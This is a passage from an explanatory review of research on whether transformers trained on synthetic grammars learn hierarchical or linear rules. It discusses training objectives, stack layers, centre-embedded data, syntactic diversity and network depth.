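$$\underbrace{-\sum_{i=1}^{11} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})}_{\text{statement and marker}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{i=12}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})}_{\text{question}}$$

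Both parts count under the **language-modelling objective**. The other four objectives all ignore the part for the statement:

| Objective | What the network sees | What it has to predict | Predictions in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | the tokens so far | tokens 1–21 | 21 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | the statement, the marker and the question so far | tokens 12–21 | 10 |
| Prefix language modelling | the statement, the marker and the question so far | tokens 12–21 | 10 |
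| Cloze completion | the statement, and the question with gaps | the contents of the gaps | 3 |
| Classification | the statement | which auxiliary starts the question | 1 |

For cloze completion, the question has a gap wherever there is an auxiliary or there was one before the question was formed, as in "___ my walrus ___ move the dogs that ___ wait?" The correct answers, in order, are "does", a symbol for an empty position, and "do".

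Sequence-to-sequence training has the same loss as prefix language modelling but uses an encoder–decoder network. Prefix language modelling uses a decoder-only network, as ordinary language modelling does.

The networks can also differ in the direction of attention. With **causal attention**, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Encoders normally let the statement's tokens draw on later ones too, as does standard prefix language modelling. Ahuja and colleagues used causal attention for the prefix model in their main comparison because the two-way version did worse in early tests. The prefix model is therefore a useful control, since it differs from the language model only in whether the training loss includes predictions of the statement's tokens.

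### Which objectives produce the hierarchical rule?

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English questions, German questions, passives, tense inflection and simple agreement, with five seeds for each combination of task and objective. They left out sequence-to-sequence training for simple agreement, because that task has no separate output sentence, and cloze completion for passives, because the output differs too much from the input to mark the gaps. In-domain accuracy was close to 100% except for classification on simple agreement, where it was slightly lower.

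Only language modelling gave high generalisation accuracy on all five tasks. Its average accuracy was close to 100% on German questions and passives, and roughly 75% on English questions and tense inflection. On every task, at least one seed reached 100%.

The other objectives did well in only two cases, sequence-to-sequence training on tense inflection and prefix language modelling on passives. In all other cases, none of their seeds reached 100%.

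The sequence-to-sequence networks may have passed the tense test with the first-noun shortcut. To look for signs of this, Ahuja and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations. A probe on the last layer of the language model identified each word's grammatical category, such as singular noun, with 99% accuracy, compared with only 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network. This is weak evidence about which rule the network learned, though, because agreeing with the first noun also requires knowing which words are nouns.

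The comparison is less fair to classification, which can't include copying examples because its output is a single label. Language models also did much worse on English questions without copying examples, so classification may have failed there because it lacked them. This objection is weaker for tense inflection, where removing the copying examples made little difference to the language models.

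All the objectives also had the same number of training steps, although one example gives a language model 21 predictions to learn from and a classifier only one. Some of the other objectives might only need more training steps.

### How robust is the result?

The default settings might have suited language modelling by chance, so Ahuja and colleagues varied the networks trained with the other four objectives on English questions. They changed one setting at a time, trying 2 to 16 layers, 2 to 32 attention heads per layer, and widths (the length of each token's list of numbers) from 64 to 1,024.

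No other setting matched the language model's 76% average. The closest was a 12-layer prefix language model with causal attention, which averaged 60%. Three of its five seeds generalised perfectly, so the other two must have scored close to zero.

With five seeds, a difference between 60% and 76% could easily be chance. Language models themselves averaged 60% with four heads per layer and 70% with one. On German questions and passives, the causal prefix model also did as well as the language models at some depths, usually the larger ones. Predicting the statement therefore seems to make the hierarchical rule more likely, but it isn't necessary.

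The evidence against the remaining objectives is stronger. Sequence-to-sequence training, classification, cloze completion and two-way prefix models failed on English questions at every setting. The same objectives, excluding cloze completion, also failed on German questions and passives when Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a loss on the output alone may sometimes be enough if the network predicts tokens one after another. This can't be the whole explanation, because sequence-to-sequence networks also write their output one token at a time. Like the prefix models that failed, these networks use two-way attention over the statement, so the direction of attention may matter as well as the loss. But causal attention is not enough by itself either, because classification and cloze completion failed even with it.

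### Objective or early stopping?

The results for English questions let us separate the effect of the objective from the effect of training time:

| | Early stopping | 24 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.03% (*Transformers Generalize Linearly*) | no seed reached 100% (Ahuja and colleagues) |
| Language modelling | under 40% (Murty and colleagues) | just under 90% (Murty and colleagues), 76% (Ahuja and colleagues) |

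Training time explains the improvement within the language-modelling row, where the objective stays the same, but not why the two objectives give such different results after 24 passes. That difference must come from the objective or from something that changes with it, such as the separate encoder.

Longer training would therefore probably not have made the sequence-to-sequence networks of 2021 switch rules on questions. This also fits the failure of the 12-layer encoder–decoder networks in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, which trained from random weights for up to 500 passes through the training data.

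Early stopping is still a plausible explanation for the failure on tense inflection, because the sequence-to-sequence transformers of Ahuja and colleagues scored well on that task after long training, whether or not they used the first-noun shortcut. However, the 2021 experiment used a harder version of the task, which could also explain the difference.

### Recurrent networks and trees

The choice of objective also affects how we should read the older results on recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a consistent preference for hierarchical rules requires a network built around the sentence's phrase structure, but they trained all of their networks with a sequence-to-sequence objective and early stopping.

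The experiments covered nine designs, combining three types of recurrent unit (the component that updates the network's memory after each word) with three types of attention. On questions, two designs followed the hierarchical rule more often than not, with median scores of 78% and 64% over 100 seeds. On tense inflection, no design scored above 4%.

Small design details had large effects on the question task. With the same type of attention, a network using gated recurrent units (GRUs) scored 78% and one using long short-term memory units (LSTMs) scored 5%, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. Unlike an LSTM, a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1. Adding such a limit to the LSTM raised its score to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered its score to 54%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and so to learn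 a rule based on position.

The tree-structured network scored 99% on questions and 94% on tense. Its encoder combines neighbouring words and phrases in pairs, following the sentence's syntax tree, until one list of numbers represents the whole sentence. The decoder splits that representation along the output sentence's syntax tree until it reaches individual words.

Several variants help to show what mattered:

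- With a tree-structured encoder and an ordinary decoder, the score on questions was only 13%.
- With trees that always branched to the right, whatever the sentence's real structure, the fully tree-structured network scored 5% on questions and 7% on tense.
- With training data that fitted only the linear rule, the tree-structured network learned that rule almost perfectly, so its design did not force it to choose the hierarchical one.

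As DuSell and Cotterell point out, this network followed the correct tree for the output sentence as well as the input. The shape of the output tree indicates that the relative clause keeps its auxiliary. That help may be one reason the network produced 69% of the novel questions without any errors, while every other design was close to 0%.

A network without built-in tree structure can also learn to front the main auxiliary. In the preprint of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU on English questions for 300,000 steps. It generalised hierarchically when trained with the language-modelling objective, but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. McCoy and colleagues had found a median of 1% for a GRU without attention, so their negative result on questions for that type of network depended on how they trained it.

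But this result doesn't refute their broader conclusion, because it covers only one task, and the GRU that did well on questions in 2020 failed completely on tense. Someone would also need to test a GRU language model on tense.

### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell tried a less demanding way to build structure into a network, using a **stack**, a list in which items can be added or removed only at the top. Stacks suit nested sentences because a program can store the main subject when it reaches a relative clause, process the clause, and then retrieve the subject.

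They replaced ordinary attention with a stack in one or two of a transformer's five layers. At each token, the layer computes how strongly to add an item to the stack, remove one, or leave the stack unchanged. Because each operation can be partly applied, normal training can adjust them, and the network needs no information about where phrases begin or end.

One version, the **superposition stack**, blends the results of the three operations into a single stack. The **nondeterministic stack** tracks many possible sequences of operations at once, so the network doesn't have to settle on one analysis of a sentence before the sentence ends.

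All the networks had about 200,000 parameters, roughly one-ninetieth the size of Ahuja and colleagues' six-layer networks. DuSell and Cotterell used the language-modelling objective but did not train past the plateau. They checked the loss on held-out ambiguous data after every 80,000 examples, stopped when it had not improved for three checks, and kept the best checkpoint.

For each novel question, they measured how much probability the network gave to the output each rule predicts. **Full accuracy** is the probability of the entire question, and **partial accuracy** is the probability of its first word. The averages over five runs on English questions were:

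| Network | Full, hierarchical | Full, linear | Partial, hierarchical | Partial, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% | 13.5% |

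The plain transformer seems to follow the linear rule when judged by full accuracy, but the hierarchical rule when judged by partial accuracy. It usually starts with the main clause's auxiliary but almost never completes the question correctly. When it starts with the first auxiliary, it produces the linear rule's question about a third of the time. It assigns about 88% of its probability to questions that match neither rule.

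A possible reason is that every training question leaves out the statement's first auxiliary when repeating the rest. Suppose a network moves the main auxiliary of "my walrus who doesn't sing does move" to the front but still leaves out the first auxiliary, "doesn't". It would produce "does my walrus who sing does move?", which counts as hierarchical on partial accuracy and as following neither rule on full accuracy. Recurrent networks often made this mistake in 2018.

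A nondeterministic stack seems to help most with the rest of the question. One such stack raised full hierarchical accuracy from 0.5% to 31.8%, although results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 19 percentage points). Partial accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.2%, a small increase compared with the variation between runs. The superposition stack helped less, and a single superposition stack lowered partial accuracy.

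The plain transformer's 64.5% also complicates the early-stopping explanation, since Murty and colleagues found an average below 40% when they stopped training early. The 64.5% had a standard deviation of 25 points and came from much smaller networks, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. The optimiser may have contributed. DuSell and Cotterell used Adam, which has no weight decay, and found that AdamW, which Murty and colleagues used, generally weakened hierarchical generalisation.

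Adding stacks did not make networks consistently prefer the hierarchical rule across tasks. On German questions, partial accuracy rose from 87% for the plain transformer to 100% with one nondeterministic stack. On a simplified tense task, in which every verb has the auxiliary "do", adding the stack raised it from 15% to 48%, still slightly below the linear rule's 52%. But on the original tense task, the plain transformer scored 9% and no network with stacks scored above about 10%. The larger plain transformers of Ahuja and colleagues did far better on that task after long training.

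## What in the training data decides which rule is learned?

The training data strongly affect which rule a transformer learns, even when the design and objective stay the same. The most direct way to influence the outcome is to add examples that fit only one rule. When 10,000 added examples require the hierarchical rule, networks learn it within a few thousand steps. When Ahuja and colleagues instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, generalisation accuracy settled at 0% just as quickly.

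Ambiguous data contain no such examples, so any influence has to come from sentences that fit both rules. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025) varied those sentences in *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*. They trained networks on the language-modelling objective, with up to 50 random seeds for each version of the data, using six layers for the question task and four for the tense task. Centre-embedded sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, and the variety of sentence structures affected whether a network learned a general rule at all.

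### What centre-embedded sentences reveal

A language model also has to predict the auxiliaries in the statement, including whether each is singular or plural. Some statements make this harder than others:

- Right-branching: "the newts do see my yak who does fly"
- Centre-embedded: "the newts that my yak does see do fly"

In the right-branching statement, each auxiliary agrees with the nearest noun before it: "do" with "newts" and "does" with "yak". A network can get both right by tracking only the most recent noun. In the centre-embedded statement, this strategy works for "does" but fails for "do", because the nearest noun before "do" is the singular "yak", while its subject, "newts", is six words back.

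A network could memorise separate patterns for such cases, but it would need many, because relative clauses vary in form and length. It can handle them all by treating a clause such as "that my yak does see" as a unit attached to its noun, "newts", and returning to that noun when the clause ends. A network that represents statements this way already separates the main clause from the relative clause, which is most of what it needs to move the right auxiliary to the front of a question.

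Right-branching statements also contain some such evidence. The grammar allows "the newts by my yak do fly", where a prepositional phrase separates the subject from its auxiliary and the nearest noun is again the wrong one. But these phrases are short and all look alike, so a network can handle them with one extra pattern, such as ignoring a noun that follows a preposition, without representing one clause inside another.

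### Changing the copying examples

The training questions all come from right-branching statements, and centre-embedded statements appear only in the copying examples. Qin and colleagues kept the 50,000 question examples from the original data and changed what the network had to copy. Apart from the version with no copying at all, each dataset had 50,000 copying examples:

| Copying examples | Result on the novel questions |
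|---|---|
| None | no run above 75% |
| All right-branching | no run above 75%, typical accuracy about 25% |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | consistently 0% |
| 99% centre-embedded, 1% right-branching | hierarchical rule much less likely than with centre-embedded examples alone |
| All centre-embedded | most runs learn the hierarchical rule |

No network learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded sentences to copy. Ahuja and colleagues, who had also seen accuracy drop when they removed the copying examples, suspect that this is because the network then has to make questions from statements of a form absent from its training data.

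Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of the table. Networks that copied only right-branching sentences scored about as well as they would have by picking an auxiliary at random. When 1% of the copying examples were centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0%, which means the networks were now applying the linear rule. So 500 centre-embedded sentences were enough for the networks to treat such statements systematically, but not enough to make them choose the hierarchical rule. Networks that copied mostly centre-embedded sentences chose differently, and since the 1% networks had also met the form, that difference must depend on the proportions.

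The large effect of adding 1% right-branching examples is harder to explain. Adding them means replacing 500 centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones. The 50,000 question examples already contain right-branching statements, so the share of right-branching statements in the training data rises only from 50% to 50.5% of all statements.

A side effect of the design might be responsible. When all the copying examples are centre-embedded, a network can predict from a statement's shape whether it will have to copy it or turn it into a question. Even a few right-branching copying examples break this pattern. The experiment changes both the pattern and the proportions, so it can't show which matters.

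Sentences that don't involve a rule can determine how a learner extends it, which bears on the debate about how children learn grammar. The networks never see a question made from a centre-embedded statement, but training them to repeat such statements is often enough for them to learn the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues see this as support for the linguist David Lightfoot's argument that children can learn a particular rule from simple sentences if the rest of what they hear is rich enough.

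The effect may be weaker in natural text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained some models on Wikipedia text that included sentences revealing hierarchical structure, and others on Wikipedia text without such sentences. They then trained both groups on further text without them. On English subject–verb agreement, the models that had seen these sentences were 61.5% accurate and the others 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

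### Changing the tense examples

In the tense task, the inflection examples themselves include centre-embedded sentences, so training covers every structure in the test even without the copying examples. This probably explains why Ahuja and colleagues found that removing the copying examples made so little difference to tense. Qin and colleagues confirmed the result and left copying out of their other tense experiments.

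They then trained networks on mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, with the share of each ranging from 5% to 95%. In this task they use "right-branching" for sentences whose subject has a prepositional phrase. They tested the networks separately on novel sentences of both kinds, which they illustrate with everyday English:

- Right-branching: "The keys to the cabinet are on the table."
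- Centre-embedded: "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table."

In either sentence, a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" instead of "are".

Networks tended to follow the hierarchical rule on the centre-embedded test sentences whatever the training mixture, but did so on the right-branching ones only if enough of their training sentences were centre-embedded. A network trained mostly on right-branching sentences therefore tended to use one rule for relative clauses and another for prepositional phrases.

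This is stronger evidence for the influence of centre embedding than the question results, because training on one kind of sentence changed how the networks treated the other kind. Unfamiliarity can't explain the result, because the networks did worse on right-branching test sentences when they had trained on more right-branching sentences.

However, agreement can't fully explain why centre embedding helps. Since all the nouns in a tense training example match in number, the nearest noun always gives the right verb form, even in a centre-embedded sentence. Such sentences may instead favour the hierarchical rule by making the network keep track of unfinished clauses. After "your unicorns that our xylophones comforted", for instance, another verb has to follow because "unicorns" doesn't have one yet.

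Another concern is that a network could pass both tests by using the first-noun shortcut, so the networks that passed both might have been applying it everywhere. Networks trained mostly on right-branching sentences can't have been applying it everywhere, or they would have passed the right-branching test as well.

Qin and colleagues also compared two types of centre-embedded sentence, using 30 seeds for each mixture. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", "the keys" is the subject of both "unlock" and "are". In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the relative clause has its own subject, so "the bear uses" comes between "the keys" and "are".

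For questions, both types of training sentence favoured the hierarchical rule equally. For tense, networks did better when more of their training sentences were like "the keys that unlock the cabinet", although training mainly on the other type still produced a clear preference for the hierarchical rule. This is surprising because the sentence about the bear seems to require more attention to structure. One possible explanation is that some networks may have been learning the first-noun shortcut, since both verbs in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are" agree with the first noun, but main-verb accuracy can't test this.

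### Unstable runs

The mixture of copying examples also affects a run's total variation, the average change in generalisation accuracy between checkpoints. Suppose a network scores 0%, 60%, 20%, 80%, 80% and 80% at six successive checkpoints. Its total variation is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0 + 0}{5} = 0.32.$$

A network that scores 0%, 0%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 80% finishes at the same accuracy, but its total variation is only 0.16 because its score rises once and never falls.

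Runs were more often unstable when the copying examples were more evenly mixed than when nearly all were of one kind. Qin and colleagues interpret this as competition between right-branching sentences, which favour the linear rule, and centre-embedded ones, which favour the hierarchical rule. In their view, this competition makes it hard for training to stabilise on either rule. They also suggest that it causes the delay in structural grokking.

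A plot of every run's total variation against its final generalisation accuracy forms a horseshoe. The stable runs are at the two ends, with final accuracies of 0% or 100%. The unstable runs form the curve between them, and less stable runs tended to finish further from either extreme. The tense task produced the same shape when the networks were tested on right-branching sentences.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a network that sticks to one rule scores close to 0% or 100% at every checkpoint, so its total variation must be low. But a network with low total variation doesn't have to stick to one rule. It could have settled at 50% by consistently applying the hierarchical rule to half of the sentence types and the linear rule to the rest, though none of the stable runs on these mixtures did this.

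The data do not fully determine the rule. When 10% of the copying examples were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 100% and others at 0%, though only the seed differed. The mixture changes how likely a run is to learn each rule and how likely it is to settle at all. Some seeds remained unstable in every mixture Qin and colleagues tried.

This helps to explain why different seeds gave different results in earlier experiments. The original copying examples are a mixture of both kinds (about 40% were centre-embedded in the 2018 version). This mixture is well within the range where runs are often unstable, so two teams using the same method could easily get different averages from five or ten seeds.

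Unstable runs also affect how to read those averages. Qin and colleagues point out that final accuracies form two clear clusters only without the unstable runs. When included, these runs fill in the middle, and the results can look like ordinary noise around a single typical accuracy.

### How many sentence structures?

A network can also be stable without having learned a general rule. This happens when the training data contain too few different sentence structures.

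Ahuja and colleagues found that the variety of sentence types in the training data affected how networks generalised in their simple agreement task. A type is a sequence of categories such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb". When networks trained on 50,000 sentences generated from only 12 types, their main-verb accuracy on novel sentences was close to 50%, with no preference for either rule. With 50,000 sentences from 120 types, accuracy was close to 100%.

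But the dataset with 120 types also includes relative clauses on both subjects and objects, while the one with 12 types has none. The larger set therefore adds centre-embedded sentences as well as more structures, and either could have caused the improvement. A similar doubt applies to Ahuja and colleagues' suggestion that their networks did better on German questions than on English ones because the German grammar is richer.

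Qin and colleagues separated the two factors. They measured a dataset's **diversity** by counting its distinct syntax trees, ignoring the choice of words. "My unicorn entertains her tyrannosaurus" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one. Each dataset had the usual 50,000 questions and 50,000 copying examples, all centre-embedded, and only the number of distinct trees in the copying examples varied. At a diversity of 1, all 50,000 copying examples had the same structure but different words.

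For each level of diversity they trained 50 seeds, and counted a run as committed to a rule if its generalisation accuracy ended above 95% or below 5%. The results fell into three ranges:

| Distinct trees in the copying examples | Typical run |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 5 | stable, but not committed to either rule |
| About 5 to 20 | unstable |
| About 50 or more | stable and committed to the hierarchical rule |

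Centre embedding alone is therefore not enough to teach the hierarchical rule reliably. All these networks copied the same number of centre-embedded sentences, but only those that saw many different structures learned the rule reliably.

Diversity also matters for learning the linear rule. In another set of experiments, Qin and colleagues used copying examples that were 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded, a mixture that favours the linear rule, and varied the number of trees among the centre-embedded examples. As before, networks memorised at low diversity and were unstable at intermediate diversity, but at high diversity they stably learned a rule, in this case the linear one. The kind of sentence thus influences which rule a network learns, and the number of structures influences whether it learns a rule that covers all sentences.

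These results also refine the explanation based on unfamiliarity. The training data must include a range of centre-embedded structures before a network can apply a rule to centre-embedded sentences, because 500 such sentences with the same tree were not enough.

### What memorising networks do with new sentences

To find out what networks do at low diversity, Qin and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy on each sentence structure separately. They also measured how far each structure in the generalisation examples was from the structures in the copying examples, using **tree-edit distance**. This is the smallest number of single nodes that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one tree into another. Two sentences that differ only in their words have a distance of 0, and adding a relative clause increases the distance because it adds several nodes.

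They compared networks whose copying examples had one centre-embedded structure with networks whose examples had five. For the networks with five, they used the distance to the closest of the five structures.

Networks that had copied only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to questions made from that structure and from structures close to it. Accuracy fell as the distance from the copied structure grew. For distant structures it was about 25%, so the networks were in effect guessing which auxiliary to front.

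The networks had done more than store the answers, although Qin and colleagues call this memorisation. Even at a distance of 0, the network had only been trained to repeat sentences with the test sentence's structure, not to turn them into questions. To front the right auxiliary, it had to combine what it had learned about questions from right-branching statements with what it had learned about this structure from copying. What it learned worked for new words and a new task, but only when the sentence's structure was close to one particular structure.

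With five structures, accuracy no longer depended on distance. This is evidence that the high accuracy at a diversity of 50 also reflects a general rule and not just better coverage. When the copying examples contain more structures, a test sentence is more likely to match one of them closely. But if that were the whole explanation, networks with five structures should still have done worse on distant sentences than on close ones.

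## How does depth affect generalisation?

In a 2023 experiment by Murty and colleagues, the share of successful runs rose with depth and then fell, a pattern called an **inverted U**. Six-layer networks did best on questions and four-layer networks did best on tense, and most of the experiments that varied the training data used these depths.

Most people would expect the initial improvement with depth, because each extra layer gives a network another step of computation. The decline at greater depths is harder to explain, and the evidence for it is weaker.

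### The 2023 experiment

Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on question formation and tense inflection, with ten seeds per depth. They counted a run as successful if its generalisation accuracy passed 80% at any point in training. The share of successful seeds was highest at six layers for questions and at four layers for tense. Most seeds succeeded at those depths, while most seeds of the shallowest and deepest networks failed.

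Given this curve, depth may be another reason for the failures of 2021 and 2022, besides early stopping and the training objective. The networks in those papers had one, three or twelve layers, all close to or beyond the ends of this range.

Murty and colleagues found that networks of every depth reached a similar training loss on question formation. This rules out a general failure of the deepest networks to learn the training data.

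However, training loss is not a sensitive measure of grammar. Suppose a network can't tell whether the main auxiliary of a centre-embedded statement should be singular or plural, so it splits the probability equally between the two forms. This adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss on that token. But the token is only one of about 21 in the sequence, and only about a fifth of the training examples are centre-embedded (40% of the copying half, going by the 2018 version). The average loss per token therefore rises by only

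$$0.69 \times \frac{1}{21} \times 0.2 \approx 0.007.$$

A difference this small would be hard to see on a graph of the whole run. Two networks with similar losses could still differ in how well they connect a subject to its verb across a relative clause, the ability that seems to matter most for the hierarchical rule.

### Are ten seeds enough?

With ten seeds per depth, only large differences are convincing. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both depths really had the same chance of success. For some invented results, the two-sided test gives:

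| Successes at one depth | Successes at another | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.003 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.005 |
| 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 |

Ten seeds are enough to distinguish a depth where nearly every run succeeds from one where nearly every run fails, but not to rank two depths that both do fairly well. The exact position of each peak is therefore uncertain, and the difference between the peaks for questions (six layers) and tense (four) could be chance.

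Even ten failures in ten runs would not prove that ten-layer models always fail. If a quarter of all ten-layer runs succeeded, all ten runs in a sample would still fail about 6% of the time ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.06$).

The curve has the same shape on both tasks, so its overall shape is less likely to be due to chance. But the experiments on both tasks used the same network design and much the same training procedure, so anything in that procedure that happened to suit intermediate depths would have affected both results.

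The way of counting successes adds to the uncertainty. A network whose accuracy swings widely has many opportunities to pass 80%. If its accuracy were above 80% at a random 2% of 150 checkpoints, the chance of finding at least one such checkpoint would be

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real chance would be lower, but a run could still count as a success after failing at almost every checkpoint. This mostly casts doubt on the height of the peak. A run that settled on the hierarchical rule would always count as a success, so the low shares of successful runs among the shallowest and deepest models are, if anything, too high.

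The peak is also likely to be too high because Murty and colleagues used the same runs to choose the best depth and to measure its success. If all five depths had a true success rate of 60%, the highest-scoring depth would still average 7.7 successes out of ten. Ahuja and colleagues used the best depths from 2023 instead of searching for their own, so their scores should be somewhat lower even with an identical method. This may explain part of the gap between their 76% on questions and the original average of just under 90%.

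### Depth or size?

The deeper networks in the 2023 experiment were also larger. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. If $d$ is the width, attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices of weights, and a standard feedforward part uses two matrices with $4d^2$ weights each. A layer therefore has about

$$4d^2 + 8d^2 = 12d^2$$

parameters, or 3.1 million when $d = 512$. This agrees with the sizes that Ahuja and colleagues report, 12 million for four layers and 18 million for six. Because every network had the same width, going from two layers to ten also increased the number of parameters from about 6 million to 31 million.

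Making deeper networks narrower could separate the effects of depth and parameter count. A two-layer network with a width of about 890 and a ten-layer network with a width of about 400 would each have about as many parameters as the six-layer network. If the inverted U remained, differences in parameter count could not be the cause.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, varied depth and width separately on two arithmetic tasks, with at least 200 seeds for each setting. In the simpler task, the network has to count from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9. Training examples contained at most 30 numbers. The test sequences contained 60, so they measure generalisation, as the novel questions do.

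One-layer networks always failed the longer test, however wide they were, but about three-quarters of two-layer networks with a width of 512 passed. The benefit of a second layer on this task therefore can't be explained by the number of parameters alone. Adding more layers improved the average score, while widening a four-layer network first lowered the average and then raised it.

There is similar evidence from language. Mueller and Linzen (2023) compared encoder–decoder networks pretrained on large amounts of text, and found that the number of parameters alone did not explain hierarchical generalisation on English questions and passives. Zhao and colleagues also cite Petty and colleagues (2024), whose work they summarise as showing that deeper networks often generalise better on tasks that require recombining familiar parts in new ways, although a shallower and wider network may be better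 for a fixed computing budget.

These results support the rising half of the inverted U, but they don't show whether the fall beyond six layers, if real, comes from the extra layers or the extra 12 million parameters.

### Two peaks

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with three to six layers on question formation. They used 80 seeds per setting, which is enough to show how the outcomes are distributed, and trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as in 2023. In the copying examples, 90% of the sentences were centre-embedded, a much higher share than in the original data. (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, who ran the earlier experiments on data mixtures, also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent check of their results.)

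The final generalisation accuracies of three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Six-layer networks formed two clusters, with most reaching 100% and some ending at 0%. A typical six-layer network therefore applied one rule consistently, unlike a typical three-layer network, and average scores could hide this difference.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the probability each network gave to the correct answers. The distribution still had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked one, so right-or-wrong scoring does not explain the two peaks. The peaks also stayed separate when all the copying examples were centre-embedded. Some six-layer networks still learned the linear rule, although this training mixture most favours the hierarchical one.

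Zhao and colleagues conclude that three-layer networks lack the capacity to learn either rule systematically. This seems too strong for the linear rule, which networks with three layers or even one had already learned in 2021 and 2022, though those networks did not have to predict the statement. More plausibly, predicting mostly centre-embedded statements makes a network less likely to learn the linear rule, and three layers are often too few to learn the hierarchical one fully.

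Two-peaked outcomes also change what an inverted U means. If a share $p(L)$ of the networks with $L$ layers succeeds, the average accuracy at that depth is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = p(L)\, a_{\text{success}}(L) + \bigl(1 - p(L)\bigr)\, a_{\text{failure}}(L),$$

where $a_{\text{success}}$ and $a_{\text{failure}}$ are the average accuracies of the successful and the failed runs. When these are close to 100% and 0%, the average is almost the same as $p(L)$. The curve can therefore fall because fewer runs succeed, even if the successful ones are as good as ever.

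On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that as the four-layer networks became wider, average performance across all runs first fell and then rose because the chance of a run succeeding did the same. Average performance among the successful runs improved throughout.

Murty and colleagues plotted the share of successful seeds, so their inverted U is an estimate of the chance of success at each depth. It gives no reason to think that a ten-layer network that learns the hierarchical rule applies it any less well. The inverted U is only loosely comparable to the counting curve, which is U-shaped and comes from varying width rather than depth. On questions, going from three to six layers also changed what a typical run learned, so the chance of success only partly explains the effect of depth in shallow networks.

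To simulate different seeds in larger models, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and trained them further. One-tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one scoring near 0% because it didn't answer in the required format and one scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or better. Here the larger model was more reliable, with no sign of a decline.

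### Why might shallow networks fail?

Shallow networks, on the left side of the inverted U, may generalise less well because tracking phrases takes several steps. A network has to combine words into phrases, and phrases into larger ones, before it can identify which auxiliary belongs to the main clause. If each layer performs one step, a two-layer network may have too few layers.

Recent theory makes this idea more precise using **context-free grammars**, sets of rules that expand one symbol into others, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". Applying the rules until only words remain produces a tree. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any grammar whose trees all have $d$ levels of rules between the top and the words, some transformer with $d$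 layers followed by $5d + 7$ extra feedforward layers can predict which words may come next. After any possible beginning of a sentence, the total probability it gives to words that can't come next is at most $\epsilon$, which can be chosen as small as one likes.

The proof describes such a network explicitly:

1. In the first layer, each attention head handles one possible tree shape and gathers the words that form a phrase in that shape.
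2. The feedforward part works as a lookup table. It matches the gathered words against the grammar's rules and records the symbol for the phrase.
3. Each later layer does the same one level higher, using the phrases from the layer below.
4. The extra feedforward layers then work from the top of the tree downwards to find which words could continue the unfinished phrases.

Depth makes this network compact because the layers can process the levels of nesting one at a time. A machine that reads the sentence from left to right, with one internal state for each combination of unfinished phrases, may need a number of states that grows like $|N|^d$, where $|N|$ is the number of phrase symbols and $d$ is the number of levels. With ten symbols and four levels, that is on the order of 10,000 states.

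*How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* (ICML 2026) describes a network for grammars in which every phrase has two parts. The number of layers it needs grows with the logarithm of the sentence's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of layers. The two results are consistent for evenly branching trees, because a tree with two branches at each node and $d$ levels has $2^d$ words at the bottom, so $d$ is the base-2 logarithm of the length.

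The same paper reports that networks trained on these grammars came to resemble the construction. Their early layers collected local patterns, and their later layers combined these into a summary of the wider context. This makes the theory more relevant to training, because a construction by itself shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

A construction also does not show that a shallower network must fail. The one by Nandakumar and colleagues is especially hard to compare with the networks in the depth experiments. For $d = 4$, it has four layers followed by 27 feedforward layers, whereas an ordinary four-layer transformer has only four feedforward parts. The construction's attention weights depend only on a token's position, and it needs a separate head for every tree shape. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that needing a head for every shape makes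 their bound loose for real text, where the number of shapes is large.

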